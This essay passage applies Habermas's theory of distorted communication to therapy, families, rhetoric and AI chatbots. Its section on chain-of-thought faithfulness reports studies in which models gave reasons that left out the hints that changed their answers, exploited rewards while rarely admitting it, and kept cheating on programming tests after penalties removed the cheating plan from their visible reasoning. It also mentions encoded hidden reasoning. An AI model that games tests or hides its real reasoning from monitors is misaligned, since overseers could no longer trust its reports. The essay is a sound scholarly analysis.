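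On this view, therapy helps patients put into words a motive they could no longer state. In *Knowledge and Human Interests* (1968), Habermas wrote of the "emancipatory power of reflection", which people experience as they come to see how they became who they are. *Habermas on Psychoanalysis as a Resource for Critical Social Theory* describes this process as repairing damaged symbols, and emphasises that Habermas applied his model of conversation to exchanges between parts of one mind as well as between people. Many psychologists now doubt Freud's theory of repression, but Habermas needs only the weaker claim that people can lose the ability to state a motive that still moves them.

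### Families that keep the peace

In *Reflections on Communicative Pathology* (1974), Habermas moved from the individual to the family. In a distorted exchange, people keep violating validity claims, and nobody objects because open conflict would threaten someone's sense of identity. For example, a wife may deceive herself about her feelings for her spouse.

Suppose a father announces at dinner that everyone is looking forward to the lake this summer. His daughter begins to say that she might stay in town, and her mother explains that the daughter only means she would like her own room this year. The mother has turned a disagreement into an agreement. Habermas lists this among the ways families maintain what he calls a pseudo-consensus, along with breaking off the conversation and pretending to return someone's affection. He sees a paradox here, since the family keeps up the appearance of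 agreement through the same validity claims it violates. The mother's remark works only because it sounds like an honest report of what her daughter wants.

Habermas thought that families with more potential for conflict solve their problems less well, and that this potential depends on how their members share power. He accepted that some unequal distributions of power are healthy.

In the 1974 essay, people whose communication is distorted still act communicatively rather than strategically, though they violate the conditions for communicative action. From 1981, Habermas instead counted distortion as concealed strategic action by someone who does not realise that he is acting strategically. The later definition fits the broker who believes his pitch, since his commission still influences him. It fits the self-deceived spouse badly, because she may be wrong about what she feels without trying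 to get anything out of her husband.

### From neurosis to ideology

Habermas also applied the idea to whole societies. In 1968 he wrote that the forces that drive an individual to neurosis also move societies to set up institutions. In an essay on Hannah Arendt he described ideologies as illusions that have acquired the power of shared convictions, because unnoticed barriers keep people from discussing what would expose the illusions. *Between Emancipation and Domination* (Susen, 2009) treats distorted communication, which expresses Habermas's acknowledgement that people are dominated, as the counterpart of the ideal speech situation, which expresses his belief that they can free themselves.

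Gross complains that Habermas virtually dropped the concept in his later work, and tries to refine it by comparing three cases. The Nazi case comes from Victor Klemperer, a scholar of Jewish descent who escaped from Dresden after the Allies bombed it in 1945. While fleeing, he made friends with a pharmacist who opposed the war. She resented Hitler's contempt for other nations, because her grandmother was Lithuanian and she did not see why that made either of them worth less. Klemperer suggested that the same might be true of Jews. She replied that their case was somewhat different. She knew no Jews and had always avoided them. After an air raid that evening, this otherwise gentle woman burst out that it was a Jewish war after all.

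Gross also discusses a less extreme case, sexist language. An airline passenger asks his wife, "How about some more coffee, hon?" and then asks a middle-aged flight attendant the same question. He may think he has made a friendly request, but she rightly hears it as demeaning.

Gross cites a survey of hospital residents in which 84% thought that gifts from drug companies influenced other physicians, while most denied that the gifts influenced them. Another study followed physicians who had attended symposia in warm places at a drug company's expense. Afterward they prescribed more of the company's drugs, and most were unaware of the change. The survey cannot show which residents were mistaken about themselves, but they can hardly all have been right. The symposium study is better evidence, because it compares what physicians believed about their prescribing with what they prescribed.

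According to Gross, distortion may affect a whole society, one aspect of its life or a single profession. Goebbels and others produced Nazi language deliberately, but Gross conjectures that sexist language was left over from an ancient division of labour. Anyone who distorts communication deliberately has to persuade people of something and also persuade them that nobody has persuaded them. Gross thinks that persuasion never works without support from institutions. Managed care provides such support when it leaves doctors ten minutes for a patient who has seen an advertisement every evening.

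These cases stretch Habermas's later definition. The pharmacist is not trying to get anything from Klemperer, and the passenger wants only coffee. They are wrong about where their convictions and habits come from, not about whether they are acting strategically. The physicians are the most instructive case, because a doctor who prescribes the sponsor's drug may want only to help her patient. The company has the strategic aim and pursues it through her prescriptions.

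### Who may diagnose it

Hans-Georg Gadamer, a German philosopher of interpretation who debated these questions with Habermas around 1970, objected to the comparison between social criticism and therapy. A patient gives the analyst authority by coming for treatment, but nobody has given the social critic such authority. An analyst who interpreted his friends' remarks as symptoms over dinner would disrupt the conversation. A critic who does the same to his fellow citizens is no longer arguing with them or, in Habermas's terms, meeting them in the second person.

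Habermas had already argued against Gadamer that "authority and knowledge do not converge". People inherit their beliefs from a tradition, but they can later reflect on it and withdraw their assent. He answered the objection about diagnosis, in substance, by saying that the critic can only propose an interpretation, which holds only if the people concerned come to accept it through their own reflection. This prevents the critic from overruling people, but it makes a refusal hard to interpret. The broker who believes his pitch will reject the diagnosis, and so will an honest broker who is wrongly accused.

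Thomas McCarthy, Habermas's translator, raised a different difficulty. Patients come to therapy because they suffer, resist what would cure them, need years to work through that resistance, and transfer childhood fears and desires on to the analyst. McCarthy finds no precise equivalent of any of this in politics. The prescribing case supports him, since the doctor is comfortable and any harm falls on her patients. In a 1986 interview, Habermas replied that the wish to throw off needlessly repressive relations is not a contingent preference but lies deep in the structure of human societies. This answers only the point about suffering. Gross proposes, as a political equivalent of transference, that people place their hopes and fears in leaders who have authority without being authoritarian. It is hard to see how people who are deceiving themselves would pick the right leaders.

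Gross does better when he argues that a critic needs to rely only on the rationality the other person still has, such as an unwillingness to contradict herself. The pharmacist already believed that ancestry did not make her worth less than other people. Klemperer could appeal to that belief without claiming to know her mind better than she did, though Gross thinks he would also have had to move her to compassion.

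### When a model's reasons omit the cause

Developers often have a language model write out steps of reasoning before it answers. Researchers call this text, the chain of thought, faithful if it reports the factors that produced the answer. A chain of thought that omits those factors resembles the account given by the boy or the broker. The cause is much easier to establish than with people, because a researcher cannot rerun a childhood without the conflict but can give a model the same question with and without a hint and see whether the answer changes.

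In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues biased prompts in two ways. In some prompts the right answer to every example question was option A, and in others the user suggested an answer. On 13 reasoning tasks the models' accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and their chains of thought gave plausible reasons for the wrong answers without mentioning the bias. In the same year Tamera Lanham and colleagues altered the chain of thought itself, for example by cutting it short or inserting a mistake. If the answer stays the same after such a change, the written steps probably did not produce it. How often the answer changed varied a great deal from task to task.

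In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues tested newer models, which developers had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that acknowledged it. When the researchers trained a model with a reward it could earn by exploiting hints, it learned to exploit them but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

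*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to twelve open-weight models. Each model answered 498 questions from general examinations and graduate-level science, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints included a professor's supposed opinion and an answer that the model had supposedly given earlier. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 runs. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint in these runs ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did.

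The exact figures deserve some caution. When Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints that appeal to sycophancy, a model's tendency to side with the user, two of the methods agreed hardly more often than chance would predict. Readers of a chain of thought can evidently disagree about what counts as admitting an influence. But whichever method is used, models often give reasons that leave out what changed their answer.

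Models of this kind write a reasoning trace before a separate answer for the user. In a keyword count, about 87.5% of the traces mentioned the hint, against 28.6% of the answers. Young infers that the models recognise the influence and suppress it in their answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) starts from the same gap and tests whether it runs almost entirely in one direction. However, a keyword count is weak evidence of suppression, because it does not distinguish a trace that relies on a hint from one that mentions the hint and sets it aside, and because a short answer will leave out most of what a long trace contains.

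If the gap is real, it also resembles manipulation more than self-deception. The broker who hides his commission could write "I recommend this because it pays me twice as much" in his diary and then recommend the plan to his client on its merits. A trace that also omits the cause is a better parallel to the broker who believes his pitch.

### Can there be self-deception without a motive to hide?

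People also give false accounts that conceal nothing. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a study in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered. Psychologists call this confabulation. Choosing from the right was nothing to be ashamed of, and the shoppers made up a sensible reason because someone asked for one. Turpin's models, which shifted towards option A and then produced arguments for it, look very much like these shoppers.

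Young's results support the same conclusion. Models acknowledged hints least often when the hint was an answer they had supposedly given earlier (35.5%) or a user's opinion (53.9%). Young had expected them to be least open about more dubious hints, such as an answer buried in a grading script. A motive to hide something shameful would be unlikely to produce the observed order, since sticking to an earlier answer is not shameful.

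A study by Cornish and Rogers, which Young cites, seems to point the other way. They gave 445 logic puzzles to DeepSeek-R1 and found that it acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. The model may be hiding help to make itself look better, but the difference could also arise because a misleading hint conflicts with the rest of the reasoning and has to be addressed, while a helpful hint does not.

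The closest parallel to Habermas's mechanism is a 2025 experiment by Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI. They trained a model on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating, for example by making the tests skip themselves. Its chain of thought often contained the plan to cheat, so a second model could catch it. After the researchers had penalised such plans for long enough, the plans disappeared from the chain of thought, but the model still cheated at a significant rate. In Habermas's account of the child, too, a stronger party punishes the expression of a motive, and the expression disappears while the behaviour continues. In 2023 Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt showed that developers can train models to encode their reasoning in ordinary-looking text that human readers cannot decode, which comes close to a private meaning under an intact public grammar.

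But the child's flight serves a purpose for the child, who cannot bear to know what he feels about his father. Baker's penalty made some sequences of words less probable. Nothing in the experiment shows that the plan was painful for the model to state, or that the model held a false belief about itself. The philosopher Alfred Mele, who rejects the idea that self-deceivers must intend to deceive themselves, still thinks a desire has to bias how they treat the evidence. The experiments do not settle whether a language model has desires or beliefs in the relevant sense, which bears on whether it can be sincere. They compare the reason stated in a text with what changed the answer, and this can be done without taking a view on whether the model has a self.

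Habermas has the patient confirm a diagnosis by recognising himself in it, but this fails for the same reason. A model that training has made agreeable may well agree that a hint influenced it, whether or not it did, so its agreement adds little to what the rerun has shown. In this respect Gadamer's objection does not apply to the researcher, since nobody is refusing to take a partner in conversation seriously. But the diagnosis also makes nobody freer, which for Habermas was its purpose.

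The user is misled whichever description is right. Suppose an insurance assistant tells the woman with the bad back that a plan suits her because it covers physiotherapy, but the size of the insurer's commission was the deciding factor. If she replies that she never sees a physiotherapist, the assistant may offer another reason for the same plan, just as the broker who believes his pitch does. She can refute every reason it gives without affecting what caused the recommendation. Developers may also be misled if they read the chain of thought to find out what their system is doing.

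It is also the developers who can deceive themselves in Habermas's full sense, because they have motives. A firm may train its assistant on completed sales and sincerely describe it as an adviser, while its staff find its fluent explanations about physiotherapy convincing. The firm would then resemble Gross's physicians, except that the commercial aim is its own. It could check by giving the assistant the same client twice, with the commissions swapped, and seeing whether the recommendation changed. The published experiments come close to this, but they used examination questions, where nobody earns anything from the answer. A firm that never runs the comparison, and would lose money if the result were bad, has a motive for not looking, which the shoppers lacked.

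## Rhetoric, emotion and narrative

Suppose the insurance firm swaps the commissions and its assistant still recommends the same plan. The woman with the bad back can then be fairly sure that money did not decide the recommendation, but she may still have doubts about how the assistant persuaded her. Even an honest adviser chooses his words for their effect. He may begin with the story of a client who could no longer lift her own child, because he knows that people remember such a story long after they forget the table of benefits.

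In *Strategic moral communication*, Fjällhed (2023) recalls that, as a communications officer, she told travellers where to find a replacement bus and designed campaigns to get Christmas shoppers to pay for presents for children whose parents could not afford them. Her profession calls both strategic communication, meaning only that they have a purpose. She objects that scholars influenced by Habermas use the same term to express disapproval.

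Planning alone does not make speech strategic in Habermas's sense. Someone may redraft a bus notice five times and still want only to tell travellers where the bus is. A charity's Christmas appeal is harder to classify. It has to move people who were thinking about something else, and its designer will probably pick whichever photograph brings in the most money. She could probably admit this, but that does not make the appeal communicative. If Habermas has to count every crafted appeal as strategic, along with haggling and threats, he must also say that good preachers and teachers hardly ever reach an understanding with anyone.

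### Greeting, rhetoric and storytelling

The American political theorist Iris Marion Young thought that theories basing democracy on argument defined good discussion too narrowly. Internet: Knowledge and Community's *Elements of communicative democracy*, a page from a university course, quotes her proposal to add greeting, rhetoric and storytelling to critical argument, so that people who share little understanding can talk across their differences. Greeting is how people acknowledge one another as worth answering, as when a speaker thanks an opponent for coming. Rhetoric is how people say things, as opposed to what they say. According to Internet: Knowledge and Community's *Storytelling*, stories matter because they convey what it is like to live in a certain social position, where the values of people in that position come from, and how they see the whole society.

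In *Rhetoric and the Public Sphere*, the political theorist Simone Chambers sets out three of Iris Young's arguments for rhetoric. First, a dispassionate tone is itself a rhetorical device, which people with something to gain often use to look neutral. Second, a demand for neutral speech mostly excludes people with less power, whose accents and manners strike others as not neutral enough. Third, a speaker who thinks about how to persuade a particular audience has to consider what its members need, which a detached speaker can ignore. Scudder (2015) reports that Young and Lynn Sanders both held that a rule admitting only rational argument favours those who already have power.

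Suppose a council wants to close a maternity ward. An official shows that the next hospital is on average twenty-five minutes away, and a woman then describes giving birth in a lay-by in the snow. She is also making an argument, because she claims that this happened and, by telling it at this meeting, that average journey time is the wrong measure. The official can dispute both claims, so Habermas has no reason to exclude her story from the debate.

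A story can suggest that a case is typical without the speaker saying so, and Iris Young's arguments do not remove this weakness. When a mother tells a council about giving birth in a lay-by, the council also needs to know how often this would happen to other women. She hasn't said, but her listeners will form an impression. Few of them would ask her whether her case was typical, because the question would seem rude, so the implied claim usually goes unchallenged.

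### Speeches that nobody can answer

Kant called rhetoric the art "of deceiving by means of beautiful illusion", and many critics since have worried that feeling will overwhelm reason. Chambers thinks Plato had a better objection, that an orator does not have to answer anyone. In the *Republic*, Thrasymachus gives a long speech and gets up to leave, but the others make him stay and defend it, which television viewers cannot do to a politician.

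She calls speech plebiscitary when the speaker cares first about winning support and only second about the merits of the case. Such a speaker can be calm. Some politicians pander, matching their statements to what voters already think. Others start from a policy they want and search polls and focus groups for words that will win support for it, a practice the political scientists Lawrence Jacobs and Robert Shapiro call crafted talk. This may mean turning a debate about health care into one about "big government". In 2007 a Canadian newspaper reported that focus groups had advised the prime minister to defend the war in Afghanistan using the word "hope" rather than "liberty".

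In deliberative rhetoric, by contrast, the speaker gets listeners to think, even if they cannot reply on the spot. Chambers draws on Bryan Garsten's *Saving Persuasion* (2006) for the idea that such a speaker engages listeners' capacity for practical judgement. Garsten places persuasion between the failures of manipulation, which bypasses listeners' judgement, and pandering, which leaves it unchanged. To persuade listeners, a speaker has to start from what they already believe and feel, which he sees as a way of taking them seriously.

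Habermas himself had come to accept one-way speech. In a 2006 essay on political communication, which Chambers quotes, he argued that the unequal relation between a speaker and a mass audience does not rule out deliberation, since members of the public can later reconsider prevailing opinions and respond to them. He needed this concession because, in his model of a speech act, the hearer can say no and get an answer.

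Chambers's distinction, like Habermas's own, depends on what the speaker cares about most, which an audience usually cannot see. Her remedies therefore concern the audience and the setting. She wants more occasions for citizens to practise arguing with one another, and she takes up Jacobs and Shapiro's proposal to publicise polling data, so that voters know what politicians know about them.

### Can reasons alone move anyone?

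Abizadeh (2007), in *On the philosophy/rhetoric binaries*, traces the quarrel between philosophy and rhetoric to an old opposition between reason and passion. Cicero held that wisdom without eloquence could never have brought people to keep faith and observe justice. Hume held that reason alone never moves the will, and even Kant, who disagreed, relied on a feeling of respect for the moral law. Abizadeh argues that Habermas inherited this opposition and sided with reason. Habermas wrote, for example, that people debating a moral question do not "give in to their affects".

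Abizadeh then asks why reasons should motivate anyone. According to Habermas, a hearer accepts a speech act because of the "rationally motivating force" of the speaker's warranty. Abizadeh replies that this phrase names the motivation without explaining it. An explanation eventually has to mention some facts about human psychology, and Habermas supplies none. By 1992, in *Between Facts and Norms*, Habermas wrote only of the "weak force of rational motivation" and relied on law to hold modern societies together. But people obey a law either because they fear the penalty, in which case reasons have not motivated them, or because they accept the reasons for it, in which case it is still unclear why those reasons motivate them.

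Abizadeh also explains how rhetoric came to be classed as strategic action. Orators aim to persuade, which is a perlocutionary aim, so oratory looks strategic by definition. This inference is too broad, since it would make a geometry teacher's action strategic as well. A doctor who uses every art she has to persuade a patient to take a drug may still stop at once when he says he is allergic to it.

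Abizadeh's most serious charge is that Habermas's ideal of discourse may be incoherent. If speech can move people only when it contains some rhetoric and feeling, then a discussion loses its power to move them as it approaches the ideal. This is convincing about feeling, since evidence that a treatment causes pain will not influence someone who does not mind pain. But minding pain is not irrational, and it does not follow that every way of stirring up emotion helps people respond to evidence.

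William Rehg, who translated *Between Facts and Norms* into English, tried in the 1990s to include rhetoric in Habermas's theory of argument. Arguments about what to do seldom prove their conclusions, so at some point listeners have to decide that they have heard enough. In Rehg's view, a speaker's character and her appeals to feeling can properly help them decide this, and are more than a way of presenting the argument.

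### What Habermas allows

Habermas concedes more to rhetoric than Abizadeh's quotations suggest. In 1981 he divided the study of argument into logic, which examines arguments as products, dialectic, which examines the procedure of debate, and rhetoric, which examines the process of arguing, and he thought a theory of argument needs all three. In a 1983 essay on moral argument he compared feelings such as resentment to perceptions. Just as seeing something gives us grounds to believe it is there, resenting an act gives us grounds to think somebody has broken a norm, though we can be mistaken in both cases. In *The Philosophical Discourse of Modernity* (1985) he accepted that science, law and morality depend on metaphor, but held that they subordinate it to solving problems.

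Together, these remarks form a reply to Iris Young and Abizadeh. A speaker may make an appeal as vivid as she likes, as long as others can still challenge its claims. The mother at the council meeting can weep as she speaks, and the official can still ask whether the road was closed that night.

### A test for rhetorical devices

The reply needs to be more precise, because a rhetorical device can influence listeners without making any claim they would notice. In 2000 the psychologists Matthew McGlone and Jessica Tofighbakhsh found that people rated unfamiliar proverbs as more accurate when they rhymed, though hardly anyone believes, on reflection, that a rhyme is evidence. "Woes unite foes" seemed truer than "woes unite enemies". The advantage shrank when the researchers told people to separate what a saying claimed from how it sounded.

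So we can ask whether any rhetorical device makes a reason easier to grasp or works only while nobody examines it. To find out, we state plainly what the listener is supposed to conclude and why, tell her how the device leads her there, and see whether she still thinks the conclusion follows. This test concerns the speaker's means rather than his aim, so its result can differ from that of the avowal test. For example, a broker who hides his commission fails the avowal test, but the metaphor he uses to explain the small print may pass this one.

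Chambers gives Martin Luther King's speech in Washington on 28 August 1963 as an example of deliberative rhetoric. King compares the Declaration of Independence and the Constitution to a promissory note, and says that America has given its black citizens a bad cheque. He means that the country promised certain rights to everyone but has not kept the promise to black people, so they are collecting a debt, not asking a favour. A listener can object, for instance, that the men who wrote the Constitution protected slavery and never meant to promise black people anything. King's defenders can answer that the Declaration refers to all men. The metaphor helps both sides see what they disagree about, and it is no less persuasive to someone who sees how it works.

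The repetition of "I have a dream" links a series of pictures of what King wants but adds no further reason for them. A listener who notices the technique is unlikely to change her mind about any of them. King had already used the dream passage with other audiences, including one in Detroit that June, so trying out words on listeners does not by itself make a speaker plebiscitary. His warning that the country will have no rest until black Americans have their rights is more ambiguous. Some listeners probably took it as a forecast and others as a threat, but either way he made it openly.

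For almost three decades from the mid-1970s, the *Wall Street Journal* sought subscribers with a letter by the copywriter Martin Conroy about two very similar young men who graduate from the same college. At their twenty-fifth reunion they are still much alike, except that one manages a small department of a company and the other is its president. Conroy attributes the difference to what people know and how they use it, and says that the *Journal* supplies such knowledge. He never says that the president read the paper or that the manager didn't. Readers infer this themselves, and anyone who asks which of the two subscribed will find that the story gives her no reason to subscribe.

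The story fails the test, but the letter is not manipulation by Habermas's definition. Its readers can see that the sender wants to sell them a newspaper, so it is open strategic action. A careers adviser who told a student the same story while secretly taking a fee for each subscription would be manipulating her.

Listeners can also lose track of where a sales pitch came from. Gross cites a survey of American consumers in which 32% of those who had seen an advertisement for a prescription medicine talked to their doctor about one. Of these, 26% asked for the medicine, and 71% of those who asked were prescribed it. The patients were presumably sincere, and the doctor hears the request as coming from a sick person, not a drug company. In another study Gross cites, half of the doctors were ambivalent about the treatment when a patient had requested an advertised drug, compared with 12% when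 the patient had made no request.

Some rhetorical devices still work on people who have noticed them, even though they offer no reason. Sad music over a film of a hungry child may keep moving a viewer who is aware of it. The music does no harm if it helps her attend to the child, but it would move her just as much if the charity behind the film wasted her money. So we have to ask what reason a device helps her grasp, as well as whether it still works once she has seen through it.

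In *Rhetoric in Democracy*, the political theorist John Dryzek doubts that any categorical test can separate admissible rhetoric from the rest. He sees democracy as a system whose many parts often need rhetoric to connect them. A crude slogan may put a neglected grievance on the agenda, where other people then argue about it properly. This is a good reason not to use such a test to decide who may speak. But the later debate does not change the relation between the slogan's author and the people who repeat it without thinking, and Habermas's theory is about that relation.

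### Looking for Habermas in online arguments

Computational researchers have tried to measure Habermas's ideas in large numbers of real arguments. Monti, Aiello and colleagues (2022), in *The language of opinion change on social media*, studied r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, others argue against it, and the poster awards a "delta" to a comment that changes her mind. They collected 46,046 posts on social and political matters, with about 3.7 million comments, 38,165 of which had earned a delta. They then used software that scores text on nine "social dimensions", including knowledge, trust, similarity, support and conflict. Other researchers had trained the software on about 9,000 hand-labelled sentences.

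Comments that earned a delta had 119% higher odds of conveying knowledge than other comments, 80% higher odds of conveying similarity, and 65% higher odds of conveying trust. Comments that showed none of the nine dimensions seldom succeeded. Expressing conflict helped a little, especially in reply to a combative post. These associations held when the researchers allowed for the tone of the comments and the political leanings of the people involved, but the researchers could not use them to predict which comments would win.

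Monti and colleagues see Habermas's "shared knowledge, mutual trust, and accord with one another" in persuasive messages. In his 1976 essay, however, the phrase describes what people have once they reach an agreement, not what such a message contains. Trust there corresponds to the claim to sincerity, and accord to the claim to rightness. Their software counts "I believe what they're saying" as trust, though the sentence is about third parties, and "My friends used to live in a large city in Asia too" as similarity. It does not distinguish "I trust you" from "you trust me". The researchers found that informative and friendly comments change more minds, but salespeople also use information and friendliness to persuade.

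They also assume that strategic action has no place on the forum, because its rules ask people to come with an open mind. But the forum displays how many deltas each member has earned, so some commenters may care more about their score than about whether the poster has good reason to change her view.

In *I understand your perspective*, Dönmez and Falenska (2026) applied the same method to language models. They had GPT-3.5-turbo and two smaller models, all now long out of date, write one reply to each of 13,504 forum posts from before 2016. Nearly every reply scored as expressing trust, often because it began with a phrase like "I understand your perspective". Trust was the second rarest of the nine dimensions in human comments that had earned a delta. The odds that a model's reply conveyed support were more than six times those for the winning human comments. The odds were 47% lower for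 knowledge and 39% lower for similarity, the two dimensions that most clearly set winning human comments apart from losing ones.

The researchers also showed crowd workers 100 posts, each with a winning human comment and a reply by GPT-3.5-turbo, and asked which was more likely to change the poster's mind. For 83 of the posts, most workers chose the model's reply. The workers were guessing how someone else would react, whereas experiments that train models to persuade can measure whether opinions change. The replies may also have differed in length from the human comments, which can affect how convincing a text looks.

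In Iris Young's terms, "I understand your perspective" is a greeting. When one person says it to another, the hearer can take it as a sign that the speaker has listened, and can ask the speaker to describe that perspective. If a model routinely opens this way, whatever the post is about, the phrase gives the reader no information about how well the model has processed her post. It can reassure her only while she does not know how common it is, so it fails the test for rhetorical devices.

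Coding of this kind can show which moves people and models make, how often, and which ones are associated with success, but not whether a comment is communicative or strategic. The friend and the broker who hides his commission could recommend the insurance plan in the same words, and the software would score them the same. Dönmez and Falenska conclude that language models can engage in "nuanced communicative actions", but in Habermas's sense of the term, this goes beyond what they measured.

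A speaker's orientation is clearest in how she responds to a good objection, which neither study examined. Monti and colleagues looked at one post and one reply at a time, and Dönmez and Falenska asked each model for a single reply. A researcher could instead answer half the comments with a sound objection and the other half with a worthless one. A commenter who concedes only to the sound objections is responding to reasons, or at least imitating someone who does. A commenter who politely repeats the claim every time, or concedes every time, is not responding to reasons.

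## Can an AI system be sincere?

When a language model gives way only to sound objections, it is not obvious how responding to reasons would differ from imitating someone who does. Suppose the insurance assistant writes to the woman with the bad back, "This plan covers physiotherapy, you ought to apply before your current cover ends, and I honestly think it is the best one for you." A broker who wrote this would be claiming that something is true, that his advice is right, and that he is sincere. Habermas never discussed programs that write such sentences in detail, so others have had to work out whether his terms apply to them, and the answer differs for each of the three claims.

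### Truth without a witness

The woman can find out whether the plan covers physiotherapy by reading the policy, and what she finds does not depend on who told her to look. If the assistant quotes the relevant clause, it gives her the same grounds a broker would. Mathematical claims depend even less on who makes them. Pütz and Esposito (2024), in *Performance without understanding*, asked GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT, whether 9791 is a prime number. The model answered that 9791 is not prime, because 97 times 101 is 9797. Any reader can see that 9797 is a different number, and 9791 is in fact prime.

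The rest of the exchange is more troubling. When the user wrote "Are you sure?", the model apologized and gave the right answer. When the user asked whether it was now sure, it went back to the wrong answer and the same calculation. A speaker who gives a warranty should stand by her claim until someone offers a reason against it, and neither question contained one. Models have become far better at arithmetic since then, but asking twice is still a useful test, because a system that changes its answer whenever a user sounds doubtful is not redeeming any claim.

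In *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, the philosopher Paolo Monti (2026), who is not the Monti who wrote the Reddit study, thinks that better accuracy would not solve the problem. For Habermas, a claim to truth involves a relation between the speaker and the objective world. A chatbot has no experience of that world, and its statements are related only probabilistically to those in its training texts. This argument is convincing for claims that need a witness, such as a mechanic's report that he saw metal filings in the oil. It is less convincing for the terms of an insurance plan, which the broker also knows only from documents. Monti accepts that a system that showed the sources of its statements would come closer to a reasoned dialogue, but he thinks it would still not be a partner in one.

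### Whose rules are they?

Someone who claims that an instruction is right needs some standing to give it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2022), in *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence*, ask how we should judge a program's different kinds of utterance. In their view, a directive such as a medical app's advice to seek therapy at once is sound if the user has reason to pursue the end it serves. Habermas would also ask what entitles the speaker to give it. An airline's app that tells passengers to stow their bags has the airline's authority under the same regulations as a flight attendant. A general-purpose assistant has no similar authority to tell a user that she owes her sister an apology, though she may find the advice good.

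Kasirzadeh and Gabriel are more doubtful about promises and declarations. Declaring war on France changes nothing unless the speaker has the authority to do so. A chatbot can promise to help if the user's bicycle breaks down, but the promise seems bound to fail if the chatbot neither understands what it has promised nor has any means of doing it.

A speaker must also be able to justify a rule when a hearer disputes it. In *Chatbot apologies*, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) describe a user who asked a chatbot running Meta's Llama model for links to its sources. It refused, and when he asked why, it replied that links might violate copyright or look like an endorsement. When he complained that this made no sense, it replied that its instructions told it not to give direct links, that it had no insight into the reasons, and that it should not have mentioned copyright. Its first answer had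 the form of a justification, but by its later account, which may also be invented, it had no information about why the rule existed.

A flight attendant may not know the reason for a rule either, but she can find out, protest, or refuse to enforce it. Monti considers this difference decisive. He argues that if developers ban a word, a chatbot can neither use it nor contest the ban and revise the norm. However, a current model can write a good criticism of such a ban if a user asks for one. The criticism does not change what the model does afterwards.

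### Something the words could misrepresent

"I honestly think it is the best one for you" is harder to assess. People judge a speaker's sincerity by her later conduct, but she can be sincere or insincere only if she has a thought, feeling or intention that her words could misrepresent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel see two possibilities when a conversational agent says "I'm so angry right now". Either we attribute mental states to it, at least hypothetically, or we make a category error, because it is not the sort of thing that has feelings. They take no position on whether AI systems could have minds, but they advise wariness about such expressive statements, with some exceptions that depend on the context.

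Monti goes further and says that language models have no subjective states and talk of emotions and preferences only because they are designed to seem human. Magnus and colleagues add that when you hear someone say "I am angry", you conclude that the speaker is angry, not that you are. So a system does not acquire beliefs about itself just by learning to repeat other people's first-person sentences.

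This argument does not apply to some of an assistant's first-person statements. "I cannot open your medical file" is a claim about what the program can do, and anyone with access to the system can check it. The claim to sincerity is still doubtful when an assistant reports a conviction or a concern for the user. Convictions and feelings need separate treatment, since someone can doubt that a machine feels anything and still accept that it has internal states that work somewhat like beliefs.

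### A partner who cannot be convinced

Monti concludes that language models are "linguistic machines", which perform impressively in conversation without being communicative agents. In *AI Enters Public Discourse* (2024) he had called their competence "structurally derivative", because it depends on claims that people raised in the training texts. He also found a precedent in Habermas's worries about genetically modified people, who Habermas thought would stand in an unequal relation to their designers because the two could never exchange roles.

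The strongest part of Monti's case concerns reciprocity. Suppose the woman convinces a broker that people who work at home get little use out of physiotherapy cover. He may then advise his next client differently, because he has changed his mind. If she convinces the assistant, it will probably recommend another plan to her and the old one to the next customer. Habermas's speakers seek a conviction that both will hold afterwards, but here only the woman ends up with one. Developers could have a model retain what it learns from its users, and Monti limits his claim to current systems.

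Even if Monti is right, this does not show that the assistant acts strategically. Strategic action also requires an actor with an orientation, and Habermas's manipulator knows what he is hiding. Monti says that language models serve ends other than reaching mutual understanding, but on his account the people who can steer a model to such ends are its developers and expert users.

### Speaking for someone else

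Perhaps, then, the firm makes the claims and the assistant only delivers them. The philosopher Philip Nickel proposed something like this in 2013, with the example of a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. She does the talking, but the request is his. In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr accepts this model for simple dealings. If a customer orders chocolate through Amazon's voice assistant Alexa and receives socks, Amazon owes her an apology.

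Löhr denies that the model works for open-ended conversation. He imagines a future Alexa that learns from its owner and comes with a manual warning that it will take about a year to adapt. If this Alexa wrongly says that the sun is shining, nobody at Amazon has claimed that it is, and the engineer who built it could not control or predict the sentence. Yet Löhr thinks an assertion normally commits somebody to the particular person who hears it, so in this case he thinks the responsible speaker is missing. He would rather widen our notion of responsibility to cover chatbots than conclude that they do not speak at all.

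In *Chatting with Bots*, Williams and Bayne (2024) discuss another objection to the proxy account, from the philosophers Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn. Someone who reads out a script makes no claim of her own, but nobody wrote a script for the chatbot's replies. Someone who is free to speak for a client, as a lawyer is, makes her own claims about what the client thinks, so she needs the understanding and beliefs that the proxy account was meant to do without.

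Together these objections defeat the idea that the firm asserts every sentence its assistant writes, but not a narrower idea, which we can call proxy sincerity. By presenting the assistant as an adviser, the firm itself claims that the assistant chooses plans to suit the client. People at the firm can know whether this is true, and evidence of the firm's conduct, such as its training records or the comparison with the commissions swapped, can support or refute it. A manual that warns of mistakes would excuse a wrong remark about the weather, but not a firm that knew its assistant favoured the plans with the highest commission.

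Proxy sincerity is weaker than the sincerity the assistant's words seem to imply. The firm can vouch for how its system selects plans, but nobody there has thought about this woman's back, and "I honestly think" suggests that somebody has.

### Assertion in a thinner sense

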